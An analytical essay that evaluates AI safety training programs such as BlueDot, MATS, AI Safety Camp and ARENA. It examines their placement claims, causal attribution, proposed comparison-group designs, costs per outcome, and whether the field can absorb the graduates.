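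The denominator is also unclear. "Graduates" presumably leaves out people who quit partway through. The homepage doesn't specify which courses or years the rate covers, whether it comes from a survey or from public profiles, or how BlueDot treats people it can't reach. For example, if the rate comes from a survey that 40% of graduates answered, and none of the rest found such a role, the share of all graduates would be 10%. BlueDot was much more precise in its study of its 2022 course, where it counted how many people in a group of 342 were working roughly full-time on AI safety.

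BlueDot's 25% figure probably comes from a smaller group than all 10,000 of its alumni, or includes many roles outside what BlueDot itself would call the field. If 25% of all alumni had landed impactful roles, that would be about 2,500 people. BlueDot writes on the same page that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well, so its graduates would make up a large part of the field.

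## How much of the movement into safety jobs did the programs cause?

BlueDot's study of its 2022 course found 123 participants working in AI safety about two years later, and BlueDot judged that about 20 of them were working in the field because of the course. An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, another program, estimated that a similar share of all its participants were working in the field because of the program. Neither study compared participants with similar people who didn't attend, so both estimates rest on judgments about individuals.

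A high placement share is weak evidence that a program brought people into the field if it selects people who already want safety careers. Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people and 75 go into safety, but 70 would have done so anyway. A beginners' course also admits 100 people and 25 go into safety, of whom 5 would have done so anyway. The fellowship's placement share is three times as high, but it added 5 people to the field while the course added 20.

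MATS selects people much as the invented fellowship does. In 2023 MATS wrote that its median scholar was a graduate student in a technical subject and that scholars generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. In its 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Ryan Kidd replies that MATS mainly tries to speed people up, and that the strongest applicants would take a safety job instead if they had an offer. That is a fair point about their options when they apply, but someone without an offer in May could well have one by December.

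### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers. From the application forms, it judged that 18 of the 342 (5%) already worked on AI safety. It later checked each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts, and sent a survey in January 2024. It found 123 people working roughly full-time on safety, 105 more than at the start. BlueDot reports this as 37% of the group, but 123 of 342 is 36%.

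BlueDot divided the 105 by what they wrote in their applications. Twenty had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 wouldn't be working in safety without the course, but in its conclusion it claims this of all 20. The other 85 already wanted to work in safety and had a rough idea of how to get there.

The true number could be lower than 20, because even the people without a plan were interested enough to apply to a course on AI safety, and a fast-growing field might have drawn some of them in anyway. It could also be higher, because BlueDot counts none of the 85 as people it brought in, and some of them might have given up without the course.

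BlueDot could have checked whether the course caused these moves by also looking up the profiles of the 108 applicants who got no offer. If 30 of them (28%) had gone into safety, that would be close to the 32% rate among newcomers on the course, which would suggest the course made little difference. The rejected applicants were presumably weaker, so this comparison would tend to overstate the course's effect.

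The course cost £440 a student, or about £150,000 in total. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 people who moved into safety, about £7,500 for each of the 20, and, if "most of the 20" means 12 people, about £12,500 for each of those.

BlueDot also claims that the course helped the other 85 find useful jobs sooner and do them better, but doesn't estimate how much sooner. Three months each would add 21 years of work, and a year each would add 85. The 20 would add 100 years if they all stayed in the field for five, so helping people start sooner could be worth much less than the recruitment or almost as much. Even at three months each, the course would have cost about £7,000 per extra year of work, not counting salaries. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years would also value a year of work now more than one later.

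MATS's 2024 alumni survey provides a little evidence on how large such gains are. In it, 10% of alumni said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time program, now online, in which small teams each work on a research project under a research lead. Its organizers paid Arb Research $10,000 to assess it. Arb's two directors had both attended the camp, and the organizers commented on the report before publication.

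Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, focused on how many new researchers the camp produces. They traced 101 people from three online camps and found 21 who had no publications on AI or AI safety beforehand and at least one afterward, not counting work from the camp project. They then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction.

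They also surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 responses, from about 10% of all participants. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. That is 17% of respondents, or 1.6% of all participants if nobody else would have said the same. Holton estimated with 70% confidence that the camp had been pivotal for 5 to 10% of participants, and was surprised that the figure was so high.

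BlueDot's 20 people are 6% of its 342 offers, which falls within that range. This agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because both depend on guesses about what each person would otherwise have done. Research experience is a crude basis for such a guess, because it excludes experienced researchers whom the camp won over and includes beginners who were already set on a safety career. A single publication is also a much lower standard than the roughly full-time work that BlueDot counts.

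### Using rejected applicants as a comparison group

In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety reviewed the published results of 17 training programs, including MATS, BlueDot, ARENA and AI Safety Camp. The reviewer used AI to find the claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What the reviewer looked for | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
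| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind the results | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

MATS is one of the two programs that report a response rate. Some of the programs with the highest placement shares are among those that explain them least. LASR Labs, a London research program, reports 90% in its recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship reports 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations.

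Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. He also thought AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programs had little reason to do the same. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps and wasn't among the 17, responded to the review by publishing its own impact assessment, including a response rate and a cost per outcome. It aims to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

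The reviewer proposes comparing applicants who barely got into a program with those who barely missed, because the two groups are probably much alike. Suppose that 18 months after the decision, 60% of those just above the cutoff work full-time in safety, and 45% of those just below it do. The program's effect on people near the cutoff would then be about 15 percentage points. The full method, a regression discontinuity design, fits a line to the outcomes on each side of the cutoff and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff, because people with higher scores tend to do better anyway. Programs could study past cohorts this way without a survey, since most people's jobs are visible online, but they would need consent or another legal basis for using the applications.

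Small cohorts make the programs' effect hard to measure. For summer 2026, MATS put 63 people on its waiting list. A simple comparison of them with the 63 lowest-ranked people who were offered places would reliably detect a difference of about 25 percentage points, but would probably miss a 10-point difference. Pooling four rounds of that size would lower the detectable difference to about 12 points. ARENA has about 30 places a round, so it would have to pool its data with other programs, as the reviewer recommends.

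It is unclear whether applicants on either side of the cutoff are alike. In the unsigned analyses of MATS applications, the information in the forms explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. This suggests that small differences between applicants mean little. But mentors rated only the people who got in, which makes any relationship look weaker than it would be among all applicants. MATS mentors also choose after interviews and work tests, so they may reject someone for a good reason that doesn't show up in a score.

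Other biases would remain even with a perfect score. Many narrowly rejected applicants will attend another fellowship, so the comparison would measure MATS against its rivals and understate the effect of training in general. Rejection may discourage people who would otherwise have kept trying, which would make the program look better. Competition for jobs would also make it look better. If a graduate takes a post that a rejected applicant would otherwise have got, the study counts one more person in safety among graduates and one fewer among rejected applicants, but the field hasn't grown. Commenters on the review suggested setting the outcome definitions in advance and having someone classify the jobs without knowing who attended.

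The method also measures the effect only on borderline participants. One commenter who has worked with ML4Good said that a cohort of 15 is run mostly for its best three people, and that the study would never compare those three with anyone similar. The reviewer replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without the program.

A commenter proposed that MATS choose at random among good applicants for one round, which would avoid several of these problems. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who insist on picking their own fellows, that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that every cohort matters if AGI is a few years away. MATS could still look up the applicants it has already turned down.

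Better evidence could also change whom programs admit, because the strongest applicants don't necessarily gain the most from training. Athey and Palikot (2026), in *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions*, studied programs for women moving into technology jobs. They found that assigning people to programs by algorithm beat random assignment by 86%, and beat experts' choices about who should get mentoring by 11%.

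### What the programs cost

A reader of ARENA's report on round 4.0 asked how much the round cost. ARENA gave no figure, but replied that it was among the most cost-effective technical safety programs because it is selective and pays no stipends. Another reader asked whether a £245,895 grant from Open Philanthropy had paid for the round. If the grant covered the whole cost and nothing else, the round cost about £7,500 for each of its 33 participants.

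Kidd puts the cost of one more MATS fellow at $40,800. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* implied a cost of only $20,000 to $25,000, but that figure may be older or leave out some costs.

| Program | Cost per participant | Cost per person in safety work | Cost per person judged to be there because of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 course | £440 | £1,400 (newcomers only) | £7,500 |
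| AI Safety Camp | $600–3,000 | – | $6,000–60,000 |
| ARENA 4.0 | £7,500, if the grant was the full cost | £61,000 (four confirmed jobs) | – |
| MATS | $40,800 for an extra fellow | $54,000, at a 75% placement share | – |

The right-hand column matters most to a funder who wants a larger field, but it is empty for both expensive programs. Each person gained would cost about $82,000 if half of MATS's extra fellows would otherwise have stayed out of safety, and $408,000 if one in ten would have. These figures exclude the value of acceleration and of the research fellows do during the program.

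### Can the field absorb the graduates?

If 80% of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026 went into safety, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year. One estimate from September 2025 put the whole field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. In an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact, its head, Dewi Erwan, said "two to three thousand people" were working full-time on making AI go well. Even on Erwan's higher numbers, those fellows would enlarge the field by about 50% to 100%.

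The field doesn't seem to be growing that fast. It had an estimated 400 FTEs in 2022, and the 2025 estimate by the same author implies growth of about 40% a year since then. At that rate, a field of 2,000 to 3,000 people would add 800 to 1,200 in a year. If fellows took all of those jobs, 32% to 60% of fellows would get one. Replacing people who leave would create more openings, but employers also hire people who never did a fellowship.

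At least one of the inputs must therefore be wrong. The field may be larger than the estimates suggest, since the 2025 count covers only organizations its author could identify, and an academic objected that it misses much of the safety research at universities. Some fellows are also counted twice, but removing a fifth of all fellows as repeats would still leave 1,280 to 1,600 people entering safety.

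The 80% figure is the one most likely to be wrong. It comes from MATS and Clay's quick count, but most of the people in the 2026 estimate attend other programs. It also includes some people who don't have a job in the field by any definition. The share of all fellows who get a safety job is probably well below 80%.

Whether a graduate who gets a job adds to the field depends on what employers lack. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many talented junior researchers were entering the field but technical organizations had too few senior people to supervise them. These organizations therefore mostly hired people who could work independently from the start. Employers gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a trusted colleague's recommendation, than to credentials, interviews or publications.

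A fellowship can provide that recommendation, which saves employers time and helps them choose well. But if the number of supervisors limits the number of jobs, the recommendation mainly affects who gets hired, and displacement could be high for junior researchers. It may increase, because the organizations expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years.

The evidence on hiring for other jobs is more mixed. In the interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one organization reported 670 applications for one special-projects job, and a hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified. A graduate who gets such a job probably displaces someone almost as good. But interviewees also described jobs that stayed open for months, and a graduate who fills one of those adds to the field.

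Graduates can also create jobs. By 2023, MATS alumni had started Apollo Research, Leap Labs, and a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A few such founders could do more to grow the field than dozens of graduates who compete for existing jobs.

### The arguments over expansion

Coefficient Giving supports its case for training with a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them for the four most important influences on their careers. Unprompted, 60% named a program or organization that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. The most common answers were university groups (25%) and the careers organization 80,000 Hours (20%). Only 2% named MATS, and 2% named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, though both were still new.

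This is evidence that organized efforts change careers, since respondents could have named a partner or their own curiosity instead. However, the survey covered only people who ended up in or near the field, and many others may have attended the same programs and gone on to do something else. Bergal concludes from the survey and from individual career stories that many new hires at safety organizations would do more good by starting or helping to lead capacity-building projects. Because supervisors are scarce, that argument is stronger for programs that develop senior researchers than for those that add places for beginners.

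Some people have worried that rapid growth would lower the quality of the field. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, an influential 2022 memo made this argument, but the leading AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year, apparently without the same worry. Slow growth looks harmful by comparison, but these companies can hire experienced managers at high salaries, so their growth is weak evidence of how fast small nonprofits can expand.

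Another worry is that the programs supply people to AI capabilities work. MATS replied in 2023 that most of its scholars would have worked in machine learning anyway, and that it selects for people who want to reduce catastrophic risk. It estimated that adding one safety researcher makes up for adding 5 to 10 capabilities researchers, because much capabilities work achieves little and safety has more easy problems left. Someone at MATS has since put that number closer to 100, and reported that alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job.

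With 75% to 80% of alumni in safety, that ratio implies that about 10% work on capabilities, far more than the 1.4% in the 2024 survey. MATS would still do more good than harm unless a typical capabilities researcher did over eight times as much harm as a typical safety researcher did good. This assumes that MATS influenced both groups' choices equally and that safety jobs reduce risk. One critic doubts the second assumption, arguing that methods for making today's models behave well can also speed up capabilities without making far more powerful systems safe.
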